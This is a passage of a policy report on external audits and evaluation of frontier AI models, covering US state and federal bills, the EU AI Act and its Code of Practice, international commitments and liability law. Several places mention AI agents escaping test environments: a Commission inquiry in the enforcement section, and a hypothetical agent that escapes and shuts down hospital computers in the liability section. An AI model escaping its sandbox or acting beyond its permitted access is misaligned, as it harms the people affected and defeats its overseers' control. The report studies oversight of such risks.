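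These laws still make audits easier, because the frameworks that companies must publish give auditors written criteria. But a reader can't tell from a framework whether the company follows it. State officials can investigate if they suspect a violation, but the laws don't require an independent party to check for violations every year.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would combine a compliance audit like Illinois's with a deeper assessment for the biggest companies. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as his main co-sponsor. In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

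The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines large developers partly by their spending. Over the previous three years, the company and its affiliates must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The bill would reach some well-funded laboratories with little revenue that Illinois would not cover. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, starting a year after the law passed.

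Much of the audit clause matches the Illinois law almost word for word, but the differences favour the auditor. The developer would have to provide timely access to "materials, records, personnel, systems", which would make the auditor's right to interview staff and examine models much clearer. A new under secretary in the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, making it harder for a company to pass by promising very little. The department would also receive unredacted copies of documents that a developer redacts for publication. Penalties could reach $1 million for each day of a continuing violation, such as going without the audit.

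The bill would also require very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The bill uses the name IVO for these bodies, but they would be separate from California's and have much stronger powers. A federal IVO would assess whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate, including for models that only its own staff use.

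The IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether that is enough. If the IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. An auditor with these powers would resemble a bank examiner much more than METR does now.

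The main difficulty is the bill's standard for adequacy. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. In the pathogen example, an assessor would have to weigh medical discoveries and the model's other benefits against a small chance of an epidemic. There is no accepted method for this calculation, and two honest assessors could easily reach opposite answers. Cotra's objection to overall verdicts on risk applies fully here.

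An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't make. The credit rating agencies faced no such threat before 2008. But an IVO might respond by recommending every correction it could think of, so that after an accident it could point to one the developer hadn't made. The very large developer would still choose and pay its IVO, and the bill would leave rules on conflicts of interest to the Commerce Department.

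An earlier discussion draft from the same two sponsors, the Great American AI Act, also protected employees who report dangers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. This weakens auditors' right to interview staff, since an engineer who fears dismissal may tell them little.

### Whether federal law would displace state law

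Congress can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. Under the FRONTIER Act, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing or incident reporting. States could still protect children from harm by AI, regulate how anyone other than AI developers uses AI systems, regulate how their own agencies buy them, and enforce general laws that don't target AI developers.

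The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of state laws the clause targets. The clause itself is less definite, because developers and states could disagree about whether "new" obligations include those already in force when the bill passes. A court might treat the summary as a sign of the sponsors' intent, but the summary is not part of the law.

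California's laws on auditors might survive even if the Illinois audit duty didn't. The clause stops states from placing obligations on developers, while SB 813 places its obligations on a state agency and on auditors. California could then continue designating auditors for audits that only federal law required.

The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal audits. It does not delay pre-emption, but developers would have a year before the first federal compliance audit was due, and the deeper assessments would not be due until a year after Commerce licensed an IVO able to take a client. If the bill passed at the end of 2027, Illinois could lose its audit duty just before it began, and the country would have no mandatory audits until the end of 2028. Congress could avoid this by letting each state duty continue until the matching federal one started.

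The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents the bill as "a single, clear national standard". That would benefit developers and might benefit auditors, who wouldn't have to write slightly different reports for each state. The pre-emption clause in the earlier draft, which would have restricted state laws for three years, drew substantial criticism, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The new clause covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. If a later administration enforced the federal duties weakly, states couldn't simply restore their own, though their attorneys general could choose to receive federal reports and sue under the federal law.

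The Illinois act lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if that standard requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the act. No federal statute currently displaces the Illinois audit requirement, and the administration's opposition doesn't release developers from it.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. The signatories promised to work with external auditors or evaluators, not necessarily both. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring an evaluator to measure one model's abilities, without anyone examining its claims or its compliance with a framework. The accord may still help by making it more embarrassing to refuse all outsiders, but it gives auditors no right of entry, and a company that drops out loses only some goodwill.

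### One developer in 2028

Suppose a developer operates in Illinois, California and New York and trained its latest model with more than 10^26 operations. It had revenue of $3 billion in 2027 and $6 billion over the past three years, and it spent $12 billion on AI development in those three years. The table shows what it would have to do in 2028 if the state laws stayed in force.

| Instrument | Kind of rule | What it requires of the developer in 2028 |
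|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires an audit | Hire an independent auditor for an annual compliance audit; publish the report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it |
| California SB 53 | Requires disclosure | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Requires disclosure | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours |
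| California SB 813 | Regulates auditors | Nothing; the developer may hire a state-designated IVO if there is one |
| California AB 1405 | Regulates auditors | Nothing; registration of auditors starts in 2029 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary promise | If it signed, work with an external auditor or evaluator; no legal duty |
| FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it by the start of 2027 | Requires an audit and an adequacy assessment | Have an annual compliance audit; hire a federal IVO within a year of the first suitable licence. Many of the state duties above would probably lapse |

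Under current law, this developer needs one audit, by a firm it chooses, of whether it keeps the commitments it wrote itself. The same audit could also cover its California framework, because a single framework can satisfy several states if it meets the strictest wording of each. If the developer had earned $400 million in 2027 instead of $3 billion, it wouldn't need an audit.

### Do mandates breed minimal compliance?

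Critics of compulsory audits argue that companies will do whatever the law lists and nothing more. A developer under a mandate has a reason to hire the cheapest auditor the law will accept. Under SB 315 a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so each ambitious commitment adds legal risk, and the developer has a reason to promise less or to make vague commitments that add almost none. METR's most informative work came from open-ended questions about where a company might be wrong, which a firm working through the ten subjects in the Illinois act may never ask.

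The failed audits of Enron and of Gujarat's plants were also compulsory, which supports this worry. Illinois has copied the part of those systems that failed by letting the developer choose and pay its auditor and not requiring anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's tests.

A company can refuse, end or narrow a voluntary audit, as OpenAI did with METR's proposal. Companies with less to hide are also likely to be the ones that admit outsiders, so a voluntary system will tend to miss the developers that most need an audit. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a bad mandate can be repaired, since the researchers kept the legal duty and changed only the auditors' incentives.

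The reply seems stronger, at least for records and controls. A compulsory audit can establish every year whether a company ran its tests and secured its weights, and the company can still invite METR to study harder questions. However, it may stop inviting METR once it has a signed report to show customers. Legislators can reduce that risk by setting minimum content for frameworks, as the FRONTIER Act would, and by having someone other than the developer assign the auditor. Illinois has an early chance to consider such changes, since its emergency management agency must report on the state's act by 1 January 2029 and recommend any updates. By then the agency may have read only a few audits, all redacted by the developers.

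## External evaluation under European Union law and in international commitments

The European Union's AI Act requires frontier developers to test their most capable models and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, test those models itself. A voluntary code of practice covers when a developer should bring in outsiders. These rules require a good deal of evaluation but very little auditing, and they do not include a yearly audit like the one Illinois will require from 2028.

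### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Under the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that puts a model on the European market. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning frontier models that could cause large-scale harm in the EU. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

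Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The article doesn't mention outside evaluators. A recital, which explains the act but isn't binding by itself, allows either internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate".

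According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology policy, told reporters in November 2026 that the act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. The act's text supports this stricter reading only if state-of-the-art evaluation now has to include outsiders. It is reasonable to argue that it does, but a provider could contest this in court.

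Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* can use its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with Article 55, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Providers that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in July 2025, have to show compliance by other means.

A signatory must have independent external evaluators as well as its own staff test a new model, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one or the signatory looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. This duty applies separately to each systemic risk. The Code names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and providers must look for other risks. One provider might therefore need SecureBio for pathogens and Apollo Research for loss of control.

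To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. "Independent" means they don't depend on the provider for money, operations or management, and the provider can't control their conclusions. The Code doesn't ban fees, so a large firm with hundreds of clients could argue that it doesn't depend on any one of them.

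The Code's access terms are generous for this field. Where appropriate, evaluators get the model's internal activations, its chain of thought, relevant training data, past test results and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and bars the provider from storing or analysing the evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model for the test.

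After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the least restricted version. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. If Anthropic's lowest access tier covered such testing, the company's right under that tier to block publication altogether would be hard to reconcile with that limit.

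Before a model goes on the market, the provider must normally send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report includes any available findings from outside evaluators, or explains why there were none. Only national security laws justify redactions to this report, but confidentiality agreements still apply to the evaluators' reports. The public gets at most a summary, whereas in Illinois it will get the audit report. The Illinois attorney general, however, has no automatic right to an unredacted copy.

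The Code does not require a third-party audit of the company, though it mentions third-party auditors as an option. Signatories must check at least once a year whether their safety framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, but they can do so themselves.

### Does a "similarly safe" model need an outside evaluator?

Suppose a provider that has signed the Code released model A in March after a full risk assessment. In November it wants to release model B, a cheaper version that it calls similarly safe.

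Model A must first qualify as a "safe reference model". It qualifies if the provider completed the full assessment and found the risks acceptable, the AI Office received the report, and there is no other reason to think the risks are unacceptable. The provider must also know the model well, which the Code assumes if the provider built it. A model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can qualify without the full assessment, but this is little help to the provider of a new frontier model, because the new model would easily outscore the older one.

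The provider then compares B with A. It must foresee no materially different way for B to cause the harm in question. B must score no higher than A, or only negligibly higher, on tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. Finally, the provider must have no reason, such as a known change in the model or its safeguards, to expect a materially greater risk from B. The table applies these conditions to invented results, assuming that B's general scores are no higher than A's.

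| Risk | Model A's score | Model B's score | Other changes | Outside evaluator needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 48 | 47 | None | No |
| Cyberattacks | 40 | 55 | None | Yes |
| Loss of control | 31 | 31 | B can run unattended for days and start other agents | Yes |

The provider therefore needs outside evaluators for two of these risks. The scores for loss of control are equal, but B's new freedom to act creates new ways for things to go wrong. The exception could still have applied if a score had risen slightly without a material increase in risk.

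If the provider can't find a qualified evaluator for cyberattacks, it may still be able to release B. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because evaluators are so scarce, this exception could matter as much as the one for similar models.

The similarity exception is open to abuse because the provider makes the comparison. The provider must justify its reasoning to the AI Office, but no outsider has to check the scores before release. If B qualified on every risk, even through an overgenerous comparison, the provider could also skip giving evaluators free access after release and publishing a summary of its report.

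Small increases could also add up. If the provider released ten more models after A, each scoring 1 percent above the one before, the last would score more than 10 percent above A. The Code seems to prevent this, since a reference model must have completed the full assessment and a model that used the exception arguably hasn't. The provider would then have to compare every new model with A. The Code would be clearer if it stated this requirement expressly.

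New evidence about A can also emerge after B's release. If A broke into another company's systems, it might no longer count as a safe reference. The provider would then have six months to find another reference model or do the work it had skipped on B. This rule doesn't require the provider to withdraw B in the meantime, though the provider may have to update B's report after an incident involving a similar model.

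### The Commission's power to test a model itself

If the AI Office doubts the provider's comparison, it can evaluate B itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can do this if the information the provider supplied is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

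The Commission can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons, set a deadline and state the possible fines for refusing. METR, by contrast, has to negotiate such access. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may question the provider about its internal tests and safeguards in a "structured dialogue". Under Article 101, fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in sales, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

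The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, including members of a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the panel has 60 members and has held its first meeting. The panel can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk. Its rules, published on EUR-Lex, call for members to be independent of every AI provider and to be paid under the Commission's own rules. The provider therefore neither chooses nor pays these experts, which avoids the main fault in Gujarat's old system of pollution audits.

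Finding enough qualified people may be harder. The AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the office's AI safety unit alone.

#### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

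In late August the AI Office used its investigative powers for the first time, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent developers of some of the most advanced models legally binding requests for information about security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Providers can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Separate requests about copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies.

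The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or order a recall.

On 6 November the AI Office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped test environments. Virkkunen told ECO and other reporters that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still didn't know how many there had been or which had happened in Europe. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Testing a finished model wouldn't answer these questions, so the Commission will also need logs and interviews with staff.

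Virkkunen said the AI Office was still analysing the answers to its first requests and could open investigations later. The Commission had not publicly announced an evaluation under Article 92 by then, so it remains unclear how well that power works against a company that resists.

### Notified bodies and platform auditors

Europe has two older systems in which outsiders check private companies under a legal mandate. The table compares them with the arrangements for frontier models.

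| Outsider | What the outsider examines | Who chooses the outsider | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator under the Code | A model's systemic risks | The provider | Findings for the provider and, if available, the AI Office |
| Expert under Article 92 | A model's risks or its provider's compliance | The Commission | Evidence the Commission can use in enforcement |
| Notified body | A high-risk product and how its maker controls quality | The manufacturer, from bodies the state has approved | A certificate or a refusal |
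| Platform auditor | A platform's compliance with the Digital Services Act | The platform | A yearly opinion, published with redactions |

Notified bodies check products such as certain medical devices before sale. A national authority must approve each body, which can't design, market or advise on the products it assesses. The manufacturer pays for the assessment but can't legally sell the product without the body's certificate. A notified body can therefore stop a sale, which no outside evaluator under the Code can do.

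The AI Act extends this system to some high-risk AI, though most providers of the systems the act lists as high-risk, such as hiring software, can assess themselves. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body if the provider hasn't followed recognised standards. The body can examine training data and, as a last resort, the model itself. Certificates last up to four or five years. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk AI won't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

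The system of certification by notified bodies would be hard to copy for frontier models, which lack agreed standards and change too often for certificates that last for years. Notified bodies can also make mistakes, as European lawsuits against certifiers show.

The Digital Services Act is closer to the Illinois approach. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row and can't take a fee that depends on the result. Illinois doesn't limit how many years in a row an auditor can serve. If the audit opinion isn't fully positive,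 the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

The first audit reports, published in late 2024, showed how much the results depend on the criteria. For example, the act requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner but doesn't define "timely". Under the Commission's audit rules, platforms give the auditor the benchmarks they use to judge their own compliance, and auditors in the first round relied heavily on them. A platform that defines "timely" loosely can therefore pass more easily than one with a stricter definition, and auditors of AI safety frameworks face the same problem.

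The rules also require "reasonable assurance", a standard from financial auditing that means a high level of confidence. An auditor can reach it fairly easily when checking that a complaints form works, but it is much harder to reach when checking that a platform has correctly judged its effect on elections or teenagers' mental health. If the auditor reaches a negative conclusion on even one duty, the overall opinion must be negative, so readers need the details to tell a minor failing from a serious one.

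Most of the best-known platforms chose large accounting or consulting firms. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia, which is run by a nonprofit, used Holistic AI, a smaller AI specialist. The choice of large firms is unsurprising because few others can review a global platform within a year, and the ban on related services excludes some of those. An AI mandate that started with similar rules would probably favour the same firms over METR.

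The first reports contain little information about cost. Article 37 makes the platform pay for the audit but doesn't require it to publish the fee, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the fee was enough for the work or whether platforms chose auditors on price. Paying for an audit is also a greater burden for Wikipedia than for Google. Any AI audit law could require disclosure of fees and hours at little expense.

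### The Seoul commitments and the 2026 joint statement

Outside the EU, most governments have relied on promises. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Koivula and Tlaie note that the pledges also include support for external red-teaming and third-party evaluation.

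The companies agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and nobody can fine them if they decide that no such evaluation is appropriate. The commitments still had some effect, because later reviewers and legislators could use the frameworks that the companies published. California, New York and Illinois have since made such frameworks compulsory for large developers.

In September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement on frontier AI (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It calls on companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore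 a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the statement at launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. By October nearly 30 countries had backed it, Jefferson Public Radio reports, citing the Finnish foreign ministry.

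The statement is not binding, and according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, it doesn't set the thresholds or create a testing regime. It also doesn't define a qualified evaluator or sufficient access. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, were not among the launch signatories, nor were Britain and France. The United States and China did sign a statement on trustworthy AI at the 2026 summit in New Delhi, along with more than 80 others, but The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* reports that it contains no binding commitments either.

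Supporters of the joint statement hope to use their markets as leverage. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries and California could together persuade the largest companies to follow its guidelines. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology replied that an international framework would be very hard to create before the United States has one of its own.

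Government evaluators can cooperate on methods without a treaty. AISI (2026) describes an international network of government institutes, founded in 2024, that develops shared practices for evaluating advanced AI. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, France and the EU, but not China. Common methods would make it easier for one country to rely on another's tests, provided that developers allow the testing.

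## How an audit affects the developer's liability

Officials enforce most of the rules on AI audits, and the fines they impose don't compensate people injured by an AI system. Those people usually have to sue under much older law on negligence and defective products. That law doesn't require audits, but it gives developers reasons both to commission them and to avoid them.

### Negligence and product liability

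To win a negligence case in the United States, a claimant must normally prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a developer's AI agent escapes from an internal test and shuts down a hospital's computers, and the delay in treatment harms a patient.

The plaintiff must show that the developer owed her a duty of care. In California, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the state Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains. The developer might reply that it had no connection with her. An audit report warning that agents could reach outside networks would weaken that reply by showing that harm to strangers was foreseeable.

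Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of caution the law expects. An audit matters most in deciding whether there was a breach because it records what the company checked, what it learned and often what it did next.

To prove causation, the patient must show that she would probably have escaped harm if the developer had been careful. If she argues that the developer should have commissioned an audit, she must show that an auditor would probably have found the weakness and that the developer would have fixed it in time. The developer could answer that even a good auditor can miss a rare failure. In the pathogen example, it could also blame the criminal who misused the model. Courts sometimes hold a company responsible for someone else's crime if the crime was foreseeable, and the developer would struggle to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable if an audit report had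 predicted it.

Finally, there must be actual damage. An auditor who finds a dangerous flaw before it hurts anyone gives nobody a negligence claim.

Product liability is stricter, because in most American states a seller can be liable for injuries from a defective product even if it took every reasonable care. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. A developer therefore can't win simply by proving that it hired a good auditor. The auditor's tests might still help it show that the safeguards worked. But if the developer had rejected the auditor's recommendation of a better filter, the claimant could use that recommendation as evidence that a safer design was available.

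American courts haven't settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead where they concerned the design of its app. The ruling was preliminary and doesn't bind other courts. It probably wouldn't help the hospital patient much, because the agent that harmed her was in an internal test and nobody had sold it.

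### The Learned Hand test

A court can judge whether a company was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden *B* is less than the probability of a loss *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

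B < P × L

An audit lowers the probability of a loss, *P*, but rarely eliminates it, so the audit's cost should be compared with the possible loss multiplied by the reduction in *P*. If an audit costs $5 million and the possible loss is $10 billion, the audit pays for itself only if it and the company's response to it reduce *P* by at least 0.05 percentage points ($5 million divided by $10 billion), for example from 0.30 to 0.25 percent. For a $1 million audit, the break-even reduction is 0.01 percentage points.

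An audit prevents harm only if the company acts on the findings, and acting costs money too. Suppose the auditor has a 20 percent chance of finding a serious flaw. A repair would cost $10 million and cut the probability of the $10 billion loss by half a percentage point. If the company is 80 percent likely to repair a flaw the auditor finds, the expected reduction is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.08 percentage points, which is worth $8 million. The expected cost is $6.6 million, with $5 million for the audit and $1.6 million for repairs, so the audit is worthwhile. If the company is only 50 percent likely to make the repair, the benefit falls to $5 million and the cost to $6 million, so the audit is no longer worthwhile.

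In practice, nobody can tell a 0.30 percent chance of an AI catastrophe from a 0.25 percent one. Courts usually ask juries the simpler question of what a reasonably careful company would have done. But the formula still shows why a very large possible loss can justify an audit that reduces the risk only slightly.

The formula also shows when the threat of a lawsuit fails to encourage an audit. A company with $2 billion in assets can't pay $10 billion in damages, so the $5 million audit is worth the money to its owners only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.25 percentage points, five times as much as the court's test requires. The company could therefore be negligent for skipping an audit that made no financial sense for its owners.

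### Evidence for either side

A clean report is evidence that the developer took reasonable care, but its weight depends on the audit's scope and depth. A plaintiff's lawyers would ask whether the auditor had examined internal tests, which version of the agent it had studied and how much of the developer's information it had accepted without checking. A limited-assurance audit of the public product would be nearly irrelevant to a claim over harm caused by an agent that escaped from an internal test.

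Following industry practice isn't a complete defence. In a 1932 case, Judge Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though tug owners had not generally adopted radios. By the same reasoning, a court could decide that a frontier developer should have commissioned an audit before audits became common, or that the cheap kind its competitors bought was not enough.

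If a developer ignores an auditor's warning, the warning is evidence against it. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI an internal report after testing its monitoring in the summer of 2026. If OpenAI left a weakness in that report open and an agent later caused harm through it, a claimant could use the report to prove that the company knew about the weakness. In California, a claimant who proves that a company consciously disregarded other people's safety can win punitive damages on top of compensation.

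California's new rules for registered auditors will make such evidence easier to find. According to CalMatters, AB 1405 has no section on developers' liability, but an auditor's report must, where appropriate, describe measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. It must also list gaps in the evidence and anything within scope that the auditor didn't assess. The auditor has to keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. A claimant could therefore get a dated list of what the company might have fixed, even years later.

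A developer doesn't have to accept every recommendation, since auditors make mistakes and some fixes create new problems. But it should write down at the time why it rejected a recommendation and what it did instead. A court will be less likely to believe a reason that the developer first gives after an accident.

### Discovery, privilege and the temptation not to know

American claimants don't have to rely on what a developer publishes. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence from the other, the patient's lawyers could ask for the full audit report, its drafts and the emails about it. They could question staff under oath and subpoena the auditor. Redactions in the public version wouldn't stop them, because courts usually protect trade secrets by limiting who may see a document and seldom excuse a company from producing it.

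A plaintiff could therefore use discovery to obtain evidence that METR had to leave out of a public report. However, discovery normally becomes available only after someone has suffered harm and brought a claim that the court doesn't dismiss at the outset. The court may also order the lawyers to keep the documents secret, so the public may learn no more than before.

Legal privilege lets a company withhold some documents in discovery. It covers confidential communications with lawyers made to seek or give legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. An engineer may have to testify that a monitoring system failed, even if she first described the failure in a privileged memo.

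Companies sometimes have their lawyers commission a technical investigation in the hope that privilege will cover the result, but this doesn't always work. After the 2019 data theft at the bank Capital One, its lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have wanted much the same report for business reasons anyway. A routine annual audit would be even harder to protect, and a company can't claim privilege for any findings that Illinois requires it to publish.

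A company may prefer not to know about flaws in its model. Without an audit, its lawyers can argue that nobody could have foreseen a later failure. If an auditor finds a flaw that would take months to repair, the company has to delay the release or go ahead with a written warning in its files. Ignorance is only a partial defence, because negligence law also considers what a careful company would have found out. But a plaintiff will find it harder to prove what the company should have known than to produce a report that its managers read.

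Lawyers may also steer the most worrying questions into privileged reviews and leave the outside auditor with a narrow scope. The auditor can ask whether a privileged review has covered the same risk, and if the company won't answer, the report should disclose that. A law that both requires an audit and sets its scope removes the company's option of not investigating a risk.

### The new European rules

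Not knowing about a risk helps a developer less under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but they don't have to prove that the developer was careless. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose servers were attacked by an AI agent would have to sue under other law.

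A developer can defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so avoiding an audit does not strengthen this defence. If an auditor found the defect before release, the defence would almost certainly fail.

Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court will presume that the product was defective if the developer doesn't disclose it, or if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. An auditor's finding that the product broke such requirements could therefore save the claimant much of the technical work. Courts have not yet decided which duties in the AI Act count as such requirements.

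In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault led to the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive, including those by businesses, still depend largely on the law of each member state. In many of those states, claimants have much weaker rights to an opponent's documents than claimants have under American discovery.

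### California's disappearing liability shield

California considered rewarding developers more directly for submitting to outside checks, by protecting them in court. SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about occupational therapists' records. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813 Latest Draft* (2025) shows that an amendment of 26 March replaced that text with a plan for private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. Each major revision after that reduced the legal protection.

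| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification at the time of the injury defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Certification creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care; the claimant can rebut it |
| June 2026 | No defence or presumption |
| Law of September 2026 | An audit that followed an identified standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case |

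The March version of the bill created an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if everything the claimant alleges is true. The bill's supporters argued that less risk of litigation would encourage investment and reward careful developers. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee called it near-total immunity, because it also protected businesses that used a certified system. In their example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving application but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer for negligence. The staff added that businesses would have a reason not to examine the certified products they used, because then nobody could accuse them of causing harm intentionally.

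Trial lawyers and consumer groups opposed this version. So did the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, although their members stood to gain from the shield. They objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies.

By May the bill contained only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The presumption was a much smaller advantage than it sounds, because a claimant in a negligence case already has to bring evidence of carelessness, and any evidence the court found contrary to the presumption could have overcome it. It probably would not have helped at all against a strict product liability claim, which doesn't depend on carelessness. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)*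 (2026) lists neither a defence nor a presumption in the June 2026 version.

The enacted text on GovBuddy provides only that an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Summaries of the bill are unreliable because many describe abandoned versions. For example, the law firm Pillsbury described a "certification shield" while the early bill was before the Senate.

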